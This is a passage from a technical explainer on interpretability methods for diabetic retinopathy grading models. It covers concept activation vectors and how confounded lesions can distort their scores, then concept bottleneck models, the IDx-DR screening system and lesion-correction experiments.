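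The high-scoring lesions match the diagnostic criteria much less closely at grade 3. Five of the six lesions scored high, but three of them (microaneurysms, hard exudates and soft exudates) are not in the criteria. The criteria do include hemorrhages, but only in large numbers across all four quadrants, and a CAV built from photographs with and without hemorrhages does not distinguish an eye with 5 from an eye with 95. Singh and colleagues describe an extension, regression concept vectors, that uses a continuous measurement instead of presence or absence. Researchers have used it for tumour tissue in lymph nodes. A version based on the number of hemorrhages per quadrant would be closer to the grade 3 criterion, but it would need photographs with each hemorrhage outlined separately.

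### Why IRMA came first at grade 2

Storås and Sundgaard did not expect IRMA to rank first at grade 2, since it is mainly a sign of grade 3. They checked the datasets and found IRMA in several grade 2 photographs, so they consider it reasonable for the model to treat it as important at that grade. These photographs are consistent with the grading scale, under which IRMA makes an eye grade 3 only if it is prominent.

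This explains why IRMA appears at grade 2 but not why it ranks first. Hemorrhages and microaneurysms are far more common than IRMA in FGADR, and a TCAV score doesn't depend on how often a lesion occurs in photographs of a given grade.

Storås and Sundgaard add that IRMA's high score for grade 2 may partly explain why the model placed several grade 3 photographs at grade 2. This is more plausible than the corresponding argument about HMA. If a step towards IRMA raises the model's grade 2 output, eyes with IRMA are more likely to be graded 2, which is the error that occurred. However, IRMA also scored high for grade 3, so the explanation works only if the step raises the grade 2 output more than the grade 3 output.

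### Masking the photographs around the lesions

A photograph with IRMA also shows the rest of the retina, so the CAV may capture features other than the lesion. Storås and Sundgaard therefore repeated the analysis with concept photographs masked to show only the area around the lesion. The results did not differ significantly, and the ranking stayed the same. They conclude that whole photographs are sufficient, but say their masks may have removed too little.

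The second explanation is hard to rule out because Storås and Sundgaard kept every masked photograph at least 520 pixels wide and high. The model took images of 620 × 620 pixels, so they expected much smaller images to give poor results. In a photograph that was originally 620 × 620 pixels, the smallest permitted area covers 70% of the image (520² / 620²). They note that the two versions of low-resolution photographs were almost identical.

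Larger photographs allow tighter masks, but even these do not isolate a small lesion. In a photograph 1,500 pixels wide, a 520-pixel square covers 12% of the image. An average microaneurysm at that resolution is 13 pixels across and fills about 0.05% of the square. The rest can include vessels, other lesions and the general colour of the retina. Lesions scattered over the whole retina may also need a much larger area. The unchanged ranking is therefore to be expected whether the CAVs depended on the lesions or on the surroundings that both versions shared.

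### Concept vectors from the STARE dataset

Storås and Sundgaard do not report the accuracy of the classifiers behind their CAVs, but Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed (2023) do in *Translating theory into practice*, an earlier privacy study of retinopathy models. They examined whether publishing concept explanations helps an attacker find out whose photographs a model was trained on, and found a possible risk in theory but a negligible one under realistic conditions. They trained three types of network on 15,758 EyePACS photographs to separate grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 to 4.

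Lucieri and colleagues took their concepts from STARE, a collection of 400 retinal photographs in which experts labelled more than 40 kinds of finding. They pooled these into nine concepts with at least 45 examples each. The concepts include hemorrhages, exudates, cotton wool spots, drusen, changes in vessel width and several other vessel findings, but not microaneurysms or IRMA. They give no TCAV scores by grade, so their study does not add a third ranking of lesions.

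The underlying directions can be uncertain. On held-out photographs, the classifiers averaged 64% accuracy, compared with 84% for simple shapes in artificial images. Chance would be 50% if the held-out sets had equal numbers of photographs with and without the concept. *FastCAV* (2025) interprets poor separation as a sign that the model has not sufficiently learned the concept. This would be unsurprising for drusen, since representing them would do little to help a network that only has to detect retinopathy. But 45 examples may also be too few to find the direction, and STARE photographs may look different from the EyePACS photographs used to train the networks.

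Lucieri and colleagues fitted 100 CAVs per concept, each with a different random selection of photographs, and used the average. The individual CAVs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.40, which corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees. In the earlier example, a tilt of only 21 degrees reversed the explanations for two of four patients.

Averaging greatly reduces this problem. If any two CAVs have a similarity of 0.40, two independent averages of 100 CAVs would have a similarity of 0.40 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.40) ≈ 0.99, which puts them about 10 degrees apart. But averaging removes only the variation from random selection, and all 100 CAVs share whatever is peculiar to the STARE photographs. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Concept activation vectors* that a CAV can depend strongly on which images represent the absence of the concept. In STARE, a photograph without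 hemorrhages may show drusen or another disease instead of a healthy retina. Lucieri and colleagues themselves call the usefulness of current concept datasets debatable because the datasets are biased and imbalanced.

### Pasting a lesion into a healthy eye

Comparing the same photograph before and after adding a lesion avoids having to choose a comparison set. In *Developing Explainable Machine Learning Model using Augmented Concept Activation Vector*, Hassanpour, Oztoprak and colleagues (2024) pasted lesions into sets of 50 healthy photographs and measured how the activations shifted. They used a small network with three convolutional layers, trained to separate healthy eyes from eyes with severe disease.

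Before lesions were added, the photographs' activations had an average similarity of 0.864 to those of a typical healthy eye. Adding a single cotton wool spot lowered this to 0.831, and adding several lowered it to 0.797. Bleeding had a larger effect, lowering the similarity to 0.808 for a single patch and 0.759 for several. In another test, the network changed its answer for 80% of the photographs with added cotton wool spots and "fatty dots", presumably hard exudates. When bleeding was added as well, it classed all the photographs as diseased.

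The rest of the retina stays the same, so the shift can't come from other lesions in the photograph. It could still come from the pasting itself, for example from visible edges, and Hassanpour and colleagues did not paste in lesion-free patches for comparison. Their network also only had to distinguish healthy eyes from severe cases, so the results don't cover distinctions between neighbouring grades.

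### Retinal foundation models

Newer retinal models often start from a foundation model, a network trained on a very large collection of ungraded images and then adapted to a particular task. A prominent example is RETFound, which has about 300 million weights, according to the review *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*. It was trained on 1.6 million retinal images by reconstructing hidden patches, with about 75% of each image hidden at a time. The review suggests that this training may suit small vascular lesions, but adds that nobody seems to have tested the idea. RETFound takes images 224 pixels wide, in which a microaneurysm covers about 4 pixels, and divides them into patches of 256 pixels. A microaneurysm CAV for RETFound would therefore need to be checked on new photographs before its TCAV score meant anything.

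No CAV analysis of a foundation model's retinopathy grades seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest work concerns macular degeneration. *Exploring the Latent Structure of AMD Severity Using Retinal Foundation Models* (2026) reports that some activation dimensions in RET-CLIP, another retinal foundation model, are statistically associated with drusen, pigment changes and advanced lesions. This association does not show that a classifier built on these activations would use the lesions.

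*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) offers a way to test concepts when annotated photographs are scarce. A model that handles both images and text estimates how strongly each image shows a concept, and a linear regression finds the matching direction in the activations of the model under study. The directional derivative then measures the concept's effect. For retinal photographs, this could supply labels for rarely annotated signs such as venous beading. Someone would still have to check those labels, and even retina specialists disagree about the correct label for microaneurysms.

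Another option is to build the explanation into the foundation model. *Towards Interpretable Foundation Models for Retinal Fundus Images* (2026) does this with Dual-IFM, which maps where the evidence lies in each photograph, but a person still has to identify the lesion there.

### What agreement with the grading scale can show

Kim and colleagues, and Storås and Sundgaard, judged their results mainly by comparing them with what doctors look for. A match with the grading scale supports both the model and the explanation. A mismatch could mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it correctly shows the model relying on the wrong signs.

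A match is likely even if the model relies on something other than these lesions, because human graders used them to assign the grades. On the international scale, every eye with neovascularization is grade 4, while only about 13% of FGADR's 1,793 photographs without annotated neovascularization are grade 4. A classifier that separates photographs with neovascularization from those without it therefore also largely separates grade 4 from the milder grades. Storås and Sundgaard balanced the other lesions between the two groups but did not balance the grades. Moving the model's activations along the resulting direction would probably raise the grade 4 score whichever signs the model used to recognise grade 4 eyes.

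Suppose, for illustration, that a ranking matches the scale in 90% of cases where the model uses the listed lesions and in 70% of cases where it uses signs that accompany them. After seeing a match, someone who began with even odds should be only 56% confident that the model uses the lesions (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7)). A match would be weak evidence for any two percentages this close together.

Lesions that often accompany a grade without being a criterion for it provide a better test of whether a model distinguishes criteria from accompanying signs. Hard exudates at grade 3, for example, scored high in the study by Storås and Sundgaard. Their model may treat exudates as a general sign of severity, or the exudate direction may also contain other damage that occurs with them. Venous beading at grade 4 scored low for Google's model, but this is little evidence that the model makes the distinction,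 because the relative CAVs were likely to give one of the signs a low score anyway.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV more directly on everyday images. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Then they tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions would do badly. Accuracy on cabs stayed high, and so did the TCAV score for the picture itself. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. Removing the captions let them compare TCAV with what each network used, but they made no such comparison for retinopathy.

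*Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) describes an equivalent test for retinal photographs, which removed lesions from the images given to RETFound and did not use CAVs. A segmentation network located lesions outside the vessels, and a second network painted over them with plausible background. RETFound's predictions changed little, while broad changes to the background had a larger effect. According to the paper, the segmentation network may have missed some lesions and traces of others may have remained, so RETFound could still have been using them.

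## Why can a lesion score high when the model does not rely on it?

Retinal lesions tend to appear together, so a CAV meant for microaneurysms can easily contain some of the hemorrhage direction. Microaneurysms may then get a high TCAV score because the model responds to hemorrhages.

### How one lesion gets into another lesion's direction

Suppose a layer computes two numbers for each photograph. Microaneurysms raise the first number by 4, and hemorrhages raise the second by 5. The model's score for a grade depends only on the second number, so its gradient is (0, 1) for every photograph.

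A researcher compares photographs with and without microaneurysms. Hemorrhages appear in 90% of the photographs with microaneurysms and in 30% of those without. On average, the two sets differ by 4 on the first number and by 5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 3 on the second. Dividing (4, 3) by its length gives a CAV of (0.8, 0.6). The derivative along this CAV is 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 for every photograph. Because it is always positive, microaneurysms get a TCAV score of 1.0 even though the model does not rely on them.

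If hemorrhages appear in 60% of both sets, the second difference disappears. The CAV is then (1, 0) and the derivative is 0, which does not count as positive, so the score drops from 1.0 to 0.

Storås and Sundgaard balanced their sets this way, but only for the presence of the other lesions, not their amount. Eyes with microaneurysms may also have more or larger hemorrhages. Suppose hemorrhages raise the second number by 5 in the photographs with microaneurysms and by 4 in the others. The sets then differ by 0.6 × (5 − 4) = 0.6 on the second number, and the score returns to 1.0.

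| Hemorrhages in the two sets | CAV | Derivative | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% with microaneurysms, 30% without | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 60% in both, equally extensive | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 60% in both, more extensive with microaneurysms | (0.99, 0.15) | 0.15 | 1.0 |

Balancing cuts the derivative by three quarters in the last row, but the TCAV score does not reflect this because it leaves out the size of the derivatives. The gradual count that Schnoor and colleagues propose would show some of the improvement. With α = 1, it gives 0.73 for the unbalanced sets and 0.56 for the sets in the last row, close to the neutral value of 0.5.

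### Why the significance test does not detect the error

The significance test checks whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. Suppose the researcher draws 20 new comparison sets, in which the share of photographs with hemorrhages varies between 20% and 40%. The difference on the second number varies between 2.5 and 3.5. Because it is always positive, all 20 scores are 1.0 and the result is as significant as possible. The test correctly rules out a random direction, but a direction that mixes two lesions can still pass because it is not random.

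The test works better when the imbalance varies at random. If the sets are balanced on average, hemorrhages may be slightly more common in the microaneurysm photographs in some runs and slightly less common in others. The scores then jump between 1 and 0 and average about 0.5, which counts as no effect in the test. Larger sets would not make the individual scores stable, because the derivatives would still be close to zero.

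However, every run uses the same lesion photographs. If hemorrhages are slightly more extensive in those 45 photographs than in photographs of eyes without microaneurysms, all 20 scores shift in the same direction.

### Red triangles

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduces an artificial dataset called Elements to test this problem on networks whose correct answers are known. Each image contains four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. In one version of the dataset, every combination was equally likely. In another, only triangles could be red, though they could also be other colours.

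A network trained on each version had to recognise striped triangles, for which colour is irrelevant. Only the stripes and triangle concepts scored high across several layers with the first version, but red also scored high with the second. The network had correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used red. The CAVs for red and triangle had only a small positive similarity, which suggests that even slight mixing between concepts can produce a high score.

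Another possible explanation is that the network treats red as extra evidence for a triangle. Every red object in the second version is a triangle, so this would cause no mistakes. Perfect accuracy therefore shows that the network didn't need red, but red could still have affected its output. Similarly, a model could use microaneurysms as extra evidence for a retinopathy grade that it recognises mostly from hemorrhages.

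CAVs can also encode the absence of a concept. In Elements, each object has only one colour, and the CAV for red pointed away from blue and green. By the same logic, if a comparison set contains mostly healthy eyes, the CAV for any lesion may partly encode "not a healthy eye".

### Classifiers that follow distractors

Even with balanced sets, a CAV from a trained linear classifier can point in the wrong direction. Training chooses the weights that best separate the two sets, and this can require putting weight on activations unrelated to the lesion. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call these unrelated signals distractors in *Navigating Neural Space*.

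The balanced sets differ only on the first number, but the photograph's contrast might also affect both numbers, raising one whenever it lowers the other. A classifier can then use the second number to cancel the effect of contrast on the first. If the numbers vary equally and have a correlation of −0.8 within each set, a least-squares classifier gives a CAV of about (0.78, 0.62). The derivative is then 0.62, so microaneurysms again score 1.0.

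Pahde and colleagues showed the effect in a similar experiment with two numbers, where the model's output did not depend on the concept. The measured sensitivity changed with the direction of the distractor when they used a linear classifier, but stayed at zero when they subtracted one set's average activation from the other's.

The error can also make an important concept look unimportant. Another experiment used generated pictures of birds in which a single body part, such as the wing or beak, defined each species. The other parts were random, so the networks had to use the defining part. Subtracting averages gave the highest possible sensitivity for all three networks, while the classifiers understated it for two of them.

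They therefore recommend subtracting averages for TCAV. This removes the influence of distractors that are equally common in both sets, but it doesn't separate lesions that occur together. The CAV of (0.8, 0.6) in the first example was already a difference between averages. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) confirmed the limitation on photographs of faces, where this method gave similar directions for features that often appear together, such as beards and mustaches.

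### When only a linear step remains

All the scores in the two-number examples are 0 or 1 because the output is a linear function of the activations. Suppose the rest of the network, from the chosen layer to the score for one grade, is

h(a) = w · a + b

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a fixed list of weights and *b* is a constant. The gradient of *h* is then *w*, whatever the values in *a*. The directional derivative is

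S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v = w · v

and the photograph *x* no longer appears on the right-hand side. Every photograph has the same derivative. If *w* · *v* is positive, the TCAV score is 1, and if it is negative, the score is 0. If it is exactly zero, the derivative has no sign, and the score is again 0.

Nicolson and colleagues therefore avoid layers followed only by linear steps. Averaging over several CAVs hides the problem without solving it. If 16 of 20 CAVs give a positive derivative for every patient and the other four give a negative derivative for every patient, the average score is 0.8, but this does not mean that the lesion raises the grade's score in 80% of patients.

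This nearly applies to the layer that Storås and Sundgaard used, the last dense block of DenseNet-121. After this block, the standard design rescales each channel, replaces negative values with zero, averages each channel over the image, and computes a weighted sum for each grade. Only the second step is non-linear. Each activation therefore contributes a fixed amount to the derivative if its rescaled value is positive, and nothing otherwise.

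For example, suppose one activation contributes 0.5 to the derivative when it is switched on and another contributes −0.3. The derivative is 0.2 when both are on, 0.5 when only the first is on, and −0.3 when only the second is on. Its sign can differ between photographs, so a single CAV can give a score strictly between 0 and 1. But photographs of the same grade probably switch on similar activations, which would push scores towards 0 or 1. If the software recorded the activations after negative values had been set to zero, only linear steps would remain and the score for each CAV would be exactly 0 or 1.

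### Scores that change with the layer

A layer further from the output avoids this problem, but it may give a different answer. Suppose adding a CAV raises an activation by 0.5, and the next step replaces negative values with zero. An activation of 1 becomes 1.5, so the next layer receives the full increase. An activation of −2 becomes −1.5, which is still replaced with zero, so the next layer receives no change. No single direction in the next layer can reproduce both results.

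Nicolson and colleagues prove a more general version. Two CAVs in different layers can have the same effect for every image only if the function between the layers is linear, possibly with an added part that repeats at exactly the spacing of the CAV. They consider such a part unlikely in a real network.

They also measured how consistent TCAV scores are across layers. The consistency score is 1 when the TCAV scores for all layers fall on the same side of the average for random CAVs, and 0 when they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on everyday photographs, but 23% of the consistency scores for Elements and 14% of those for everyday photographs were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers fell on the opposite side from the rest. In one case, crosses counted for a class in one layer and against it in a neighbouring layer, even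 though classifiers could recognise shapes from either layer with more than 93% accuracy.

Storås and Sundgaard tested only one layer. Repeating their analysis in other layers would need no new lesion annotations. *GCAV* (2025) proposes a global CAV and reports that it makes scores vary less across layers, with similar average scores. But consistent scores are limited evidence that the model relies on a lesion, because the same example photographs are used at every layer. If microaneurysms and hemorrhages occur together in those photographs, the scores may be wrong in the same way at every layer.

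### Scores that change with the example photographs

Plausible and consistent scores can still be unreliable, as a test on skin cancer shows. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, then fitted CAVs for signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular blood vessels. With random comparison photographs, the classifiers behind these CAVs reached only 50–65% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the comparison photographs were ones that experts had labelled as lacking the sign.

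Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither type of comparison gave meaningful TCAV scores for the medical signs, although irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. When the comparison photographs lacked the sign, CAVs for opposite findings were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. For example, the CAV for regular blood vessels was most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels, probably because both used the same comparison photographs.

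This result matters for retinopathy because researchers have judged retinal TCAV scores mainly by how well they match the grading scale. The melanoma scores would have passed a similar check. The accuracies are also close to the 64% that Lucieri and colleagues reported for their retinal concepts. A table of similarities between CAVs would be a further check. If the CAVs for microaneurysms and hard exudates were nearly parallel, their separate scores would be little evidence of which lesion the model used.

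The position of a lesion can affect the CAV too. When Nicolson and colleagues fitted CAVs to images with stripes only on the left or right, the directions depended on the side. The optic disc appears on opposite sides in fundus photographs of left and right eyes. If the lesion photographs include more right eyes than the comparison photographs, the CAV may partly describe the position of the disc. Randomly flipping the example photographs would reduce this risk, and it improved the accuracy of some of the melanoma CAVs.

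Separate CAVs for hemorrhages in each quadrant could also show whether a model responds to hemorrhages in all four. This would be useful because hemorrhages count towards grade 3 only if they are numerous in every quadrant. It would require enough photographs with hemorrhages concentrated in one quadrant.

### Directions from another camera

A CAV may also fail on photographs from another camera or clinic. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies a related method that adds a concept layer to a trained network. It shows that a concept classifier's error on new images can grow with how much those images differ from the ones used to fit it, even if the definition of the concept stays the same. The paper suggests training another classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. If that classifier can do so easily, the concept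 classifier is more likely to fail.

In Storås and Sundgaard's study, this risk is greatest for IRMA and neovascularization, because all the example photographs of these lesions came from FGADR. FGADR supplies only 22% of the grade 4 photographs in their combined data, so most of the eyes tested for neovascularization probably came from other collections. The experiments by Schmalwasser and colleagues used birds, everyday objects and Elements, so they don't show how much differences between retinal cameras matter.

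Mixing collections is also risky because a classifier might separate the sets by camera instead of by lesion. All 81 IDRiD photographs show microaneurysms, so none can serve as a comparison for that lesion. But IDRiD makes up only about 4% of the available photographs with microaneurysms, or roughly two in a random set of 45, so the effect on this CAV is probably small.

### Comparing lesions directly

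A relative CAV can avoid this problem by comparing hemorrhages with microaneurysms directly. In the original example, suppose 70% of the photographs with hemorrhages also show microaneurysms. The photographs with hemorrhages then have average activations of (2.8, 5), and those with microaneurysms have average activations of (4, 4.5). The relative CAV for hemorrhages points along the difference, (−1.2, 0.5). The model uses only the second number, so the derivative in that direction is positive and hemorrhages correctly score higher.

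But the comparison can fail if the model uses both lesions. Suppose the output is the first number plus twice the second. Microaneurysms then add 4 to the output and hemorrhages add 10, but the output changes by −1.2 + 2 × 0.5 = −0.2 along (−1.2, 0.5), so hemorrhages get a relative TCAV score of 0. This happens because nearly all the photographs with microaneurysms also show hemorrhages, so the two sets differ mainly in their microaneurysms.

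Erogullari and colleagues instead adjust the CAVs to be as nearly perpendicular to each other as possible, while checking that they still separate photographs with and without each concept. On photographs of faces and artificial birds, they made the CAVs almost completely perpendicular with little loss of accuracy. But they warn that enforcing this too strongly can produce arbitrary directions.

Even after two CAVs are made perpendicular, one lesion's CAV can still point partly in the other lesion's direction. In the example, suppose microaneurysms appear in 10% of the photographs without hemorrhages. The hemorrhage CAV is then about (0.43, 0.90). Turning it and the microaneurysm CAV by equal amounts until they are perpendicular gives a microaneurysm CAV of about (0.995, 0.098). The derivative falls from 0.6 to about 0.1, but the TCAV score stays at 1.0. This adjustment would therefore work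 better with a measure that includes the size of the derivatives.

### What the caption experiment shows

The strongest evidence for TCAV is Kim and colleagues' experiment with printed captions, in which the scores closely followed each network's accuracy on pictures without captions. Heatmaps were much less informative, since 50 people who looked at them identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

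Accuracy without captions is only an approximate measure of what a network used. High accuracy means the network could recognise the object from the picture alone, but it may still have used the caption when there was one. Even so, the experiment shows that TCAV can distinguish two signals that occur together in the training data, as in the set with no wrong captions, where every picture of a cab had the word "cab" printed on it.

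The example images probably made this possible. For the caption CAVs, Kim and colleagues kept the caption and shuffled all the other pixels, which removed the recognisable object. In the version of Elements where only triangles were red, every example of red also contained a triangle. Retinal photographs are more like those Elements images, because an eye with microaneurysms usually has other lesions and researchers cannot shuffle the rest of the retina without destroying the context in which a lesion normally appears.

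A printed word is also large, high in contrast and always in the same place, while a microaneurysm covers only a few pixels and can appear almost anywhere. The caption result therefore applies best to large, distinctive signs that researchers can show separately, such as laser scars. It provides little support for ranking microaneurysms against hemorrhages.

Hassanpour and colleagues pasted one type of lesion into photographs of healthy eyes. This could provide examples that better isolate the lesion, if the network does not respond to traces of the editing. Removing the same lesion from photographs of diseased eyes and grading them again would give a separate measure of what the model relies on, as the pictures without captions did.

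## What happens when a model must grade through the lesions?

Researchers use concept activation vectors to analyze a network that has already learned to grade, usually without lesion labels. They can instead build a network that predicts the lesions from the photograph and computes the grade from those predictions alone.

### Systems built from lesion detectors

This design is older than deep learning. Some early programs used hand-written image processing to extract blood vessels and hard exudates, then passed the measurements to a small neural network, according to *An interpretable multiple-instance approach for the detection of referable diabetic retinopathy*.

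IDx-DR, a commercial screening system, also works from lesions. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes separate detectors for microaneurysms, hemorrhages, exudates and other signs. The developers trained the detectors independently on a total of more than a million small patches of retinal images. A separately trained algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a single decision on whether the patient has macular edema or more than mild retinopathy.

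Better detectors improved the decision in Abràmoff's *Improved Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy on a Publicly Available Dataset*, which compares a program that uses deep learning with an otherwise almost identical older one. Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the program flags, did not change significantly. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it clears, rose significantly above the older program's range of 55.7–63.0%.

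The 2018 trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care practices, and 819 of them had data complete enough for full analysis. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR that year, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (2018) created a new device category for it, "retinal diagnostic software device".

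The trial measured the accuracy of the system's decisions but not of its lesion detectors. The system could output only "detected", "not detected" or "insufficient quality", so the clinic received no list of lesions to check, and the source code is not public.

Even so, knowing that the system works from lesions helps explain some of its errors. Specificity was higher in patients over 65, and Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that the system can mistake the shiny inner membrane of younger retinas for exudates. The system also flagged 13 of the 26 patients (50%) with drusen or atrophy of the pigment layer, compared with 29% of all analysed patients. Confusing drusen with exudates could explain this, but the numbers are small and some of the 13 may also have had retinopathy.

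Later systems have tried to show how the lesions lead to the grade. In *An effective and comprehensible method to detect and evaluate retinal damage*, Dao, Trinh and Nguyen (2023) criticize earlier models for displaying lesions without explaining how these determined the severity. Their system segments the lesions and aims to explain its assessment of all five stages.

### How a concept bottleneck works

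Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a general method for building neural networks this way. The model has two parts:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

- *x* is the photograph.
- *g* predicts the concepts, and ĉ is the resulting list, with one number per lesion.
- *f* computes the grade ŷ from that list and receives no other information.

To make one, a researcher can take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one number per lesion, and train that layer to match lesion labels. The training photographs need both lesion labels and grades, but new photographs need neither. There are three ways to train the two parts:

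| Training | What the lesion predictor learns from | What the grade predictor receives during training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Lesion labels | True lesion labels |
| Sequential | Lesion labels | Predictions from the finished lesion predictor |
| Joint | Lesion labels and grades together | Predictions from the lesion predictor as it learns |

With independent training, the grade predictor receives uncertain or mistaken lesion predictions only once the model is in use. Sequential training lets it adapt to patterns in the lesion predictor's output. If the lesion predictor often gives neovascularization a low value even when new vessels are present, the grade predictor can learn to respond to slightly raised values.

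Joint training minimises the sum

penalty for the grade + λ × penalty for the lesions

where λ sets how much the lesions matter. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. As it approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary grading model whose "lesion" numbers need not match the lesions. At values in between, the lesion predictions can shift to help the grade, which is one source of leakage.

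The main attraction of a bottleneck is concept correction, in which a doctor replaces a wrong lesion prediction with the true value and the model recomputes the grade. Suppose the score for grade 3 is 1 + 2 × IRMA and the score for grade 4 is −1 + 5 × neovascularization. If the model predicts 0.3 for IRMA and 0.1 for neovascularization, the scores are 1.6 and −0.5, so the grade is 3. If a doctor sees neovascularization and changes the 0.1 to 1, the score for grade 4 rises to 4, which is higher than 1.6, so the grade changes to 4. Storås and Sundgaard show a real case in which their model missed neovascularization and corrected the grade once they supplied it.

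Correcting a lesion prediction shows exactly how the grade depends on it, whereas a TCAV score only measures how often a small step raises the output. However, Koh and colleagues stress that a correction changes a value inside the model, not the lesion itself. If the hemorrhage prediction responds to something else in the photograph, correcting it will still change the grade.

On 36,369 knee X-rays, concept bottleneck models using ten findings that radiologists consider when grading arthritis graded about as accurately as an unconstrained model. The sequential version matched that model with about a quarter of the data. Correcting two findings reduced the typical grading error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. The bottleneck models also predicted the findings better than linear classifiers fitted to an ordinary model's activations, with typical errors of 0.53 and 0.68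 respectively. This supports training a network on lesions where labels exist, instead of looking for lesion directions in its activations afterwards.

### Six lesions on FGADR

Storås and Sundgaard built a sequential bottleneck for retinopathy. They started from the weights of their DenseNet-121 grading model and retrained it to predict the six lesions in FGADR. They then fitted a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the lesion predictions for each grade. They also trained a bottleneck without IRMA and neovascularization, which let them add photographs from DDR, IDRiD and DIARETDB1. They included grade 0 photographs with no lesions to discourage the models from always predicting the most common lesions.

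| Model | Accuracy, FGADR | Balanced accuracy, FGADR | Accuracy, combined test set | Balanced accuracy, combined test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 66.7% | 55.2% | 81.2% | 62.3% |
| Bottleneck, six lesions | 55.0% | 56.0% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Bottleneck, four lesions | 52.9% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 44.8% |

The six-lesion model's 24.8% accuracy is far below the roughly 68% a model would get by calling every eye healthy. The six-lesion model was trained on few healthy eyes, and it recognised at most about 37% of the healthy eyes in the combined test set (24.8 / 67.8). It would have reached 37% only if it graded every diseased eye wrongly.

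The training data probably explain most of this collapse. The four-lesion model grades through an even narrower bottleneck, yet it reached 71.9%. Removing two useful lesions should not improve grading, so the gain must come mainly from the added photographs. But 71.9% is only slightly better than calling every eye healthy, and the model's balanced accuracy was 17.5 points below the unconstrained model's.

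The effect of the bottleneck is harder to isolate. The unconstrained model was trained on a collection that included FGADR's training photographs and was 23 times the size of FGADR. The six-lesion network started from that model's weights, so it could also draw on what the model had learned from the larger collection. A fair comparison would retrain an unconstrained network from the same starting weights on the same FGADR photographs, using only their grades. Without that comparison, the 11.7-point gap in accuracy on FGADR could come from the bottleneck, the smaller training set or both.

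The test set is also small. The accuracies reported for FGADR all correspond to whole numbers of photographs if the test set had 189 of them, about a tenth of the dataset. The unconstrained model would then have graded 126 correctly and the six-lesion bottleneck 104. If the test set had the same mix of grades as FGADR, about ten of its photographs would be grade 0, and grading one of those differently would change balanced accuracy by about 2 points. The bottleneck's lead of 0.8 points in balanced accuracy is therefore too small to matter.

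The six-lesion model got 86.2% of its lesion predictions right, compared with 82.5% for the four-lesion model. But IRMA and neovascularization are so rare in FGADR that always answering "absent" would be right for about 91% and 97% of the photographs, respectively. If the six-lesion model did no better than that on these two, its accuracy on the other four would have averaged about 82%, almost the same as the four-lesion model's. Its higher overall accuracy is therefore not evidence that learning more lesions helped it recognise each one.

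Storås and Sundgaard conclude that TCAV offers the better balance of performance and explanation until larger datasets have both kinds of label. This is reasonable for the available data, but their experiment does not show that a bottleneck must grade worse.

### What happened when the lesions were corrected

With an accuracy of 86.2%, the six-lesion model made a little under one lesion error per photograph. Storås and Sundgaard used the dataset's labels to correct these errors in two experiments, one covering the whole FGADR test set and the other only the photographs that the model had misgraded.

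| Correction | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Correct grades out of 189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 56.0% | 104 |
| Whole test set | 54.0% | 59.0% | 102 |
| Misgraded photographs only | 64.6% | 69.4% | 122 |

The last column again assumes 189 photographs. Correcting only the misgraded ones can't turn a right grade into a wrong one, so the increase from 104 to 122 means that 18 grades became correct. The same 18 should have become correct when the whole test set was corrected. Since the total instead fell to 102, about 20 grades that had been right must have become wrong. (The number is approximate because the two experiments may not have corrected exactly the same lesions. Across the whole test set, results were best with five of the six corrected, and adding hemorrhages brought no further improvement.)

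The 69.4% therefore does not describe what a doctor could expect from correcting the model's lesions. Choosing which photographs to correct requires knowing the true grade of each one, and a doctor who knows the grade doesn't need the model to compute it. She might correct only the eyes whose grade looks suspicious, but the benefit would depend on how well she could spot wrong grades.

The benefit was much smaller across the whole test set, which is closer to ordinary use. Balanced accuracy rose by 3 points. Correctly grading one or two more grade 0 photographs would produce the same rise. Even with the true lesions, the model misgraded 67 of the 85 photographs it had originally got wrong.

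### Does listing only which lesions are present explain the small gain?

The labels that Storås and Sundgaard supplied record only whether each lesion is present. As the two-eye example showed, such a list can't always separate grade 2 from grade 3, and these two grades make up 67% of FGADR. Correcting the list should therefore help less with these photographs than with the others.

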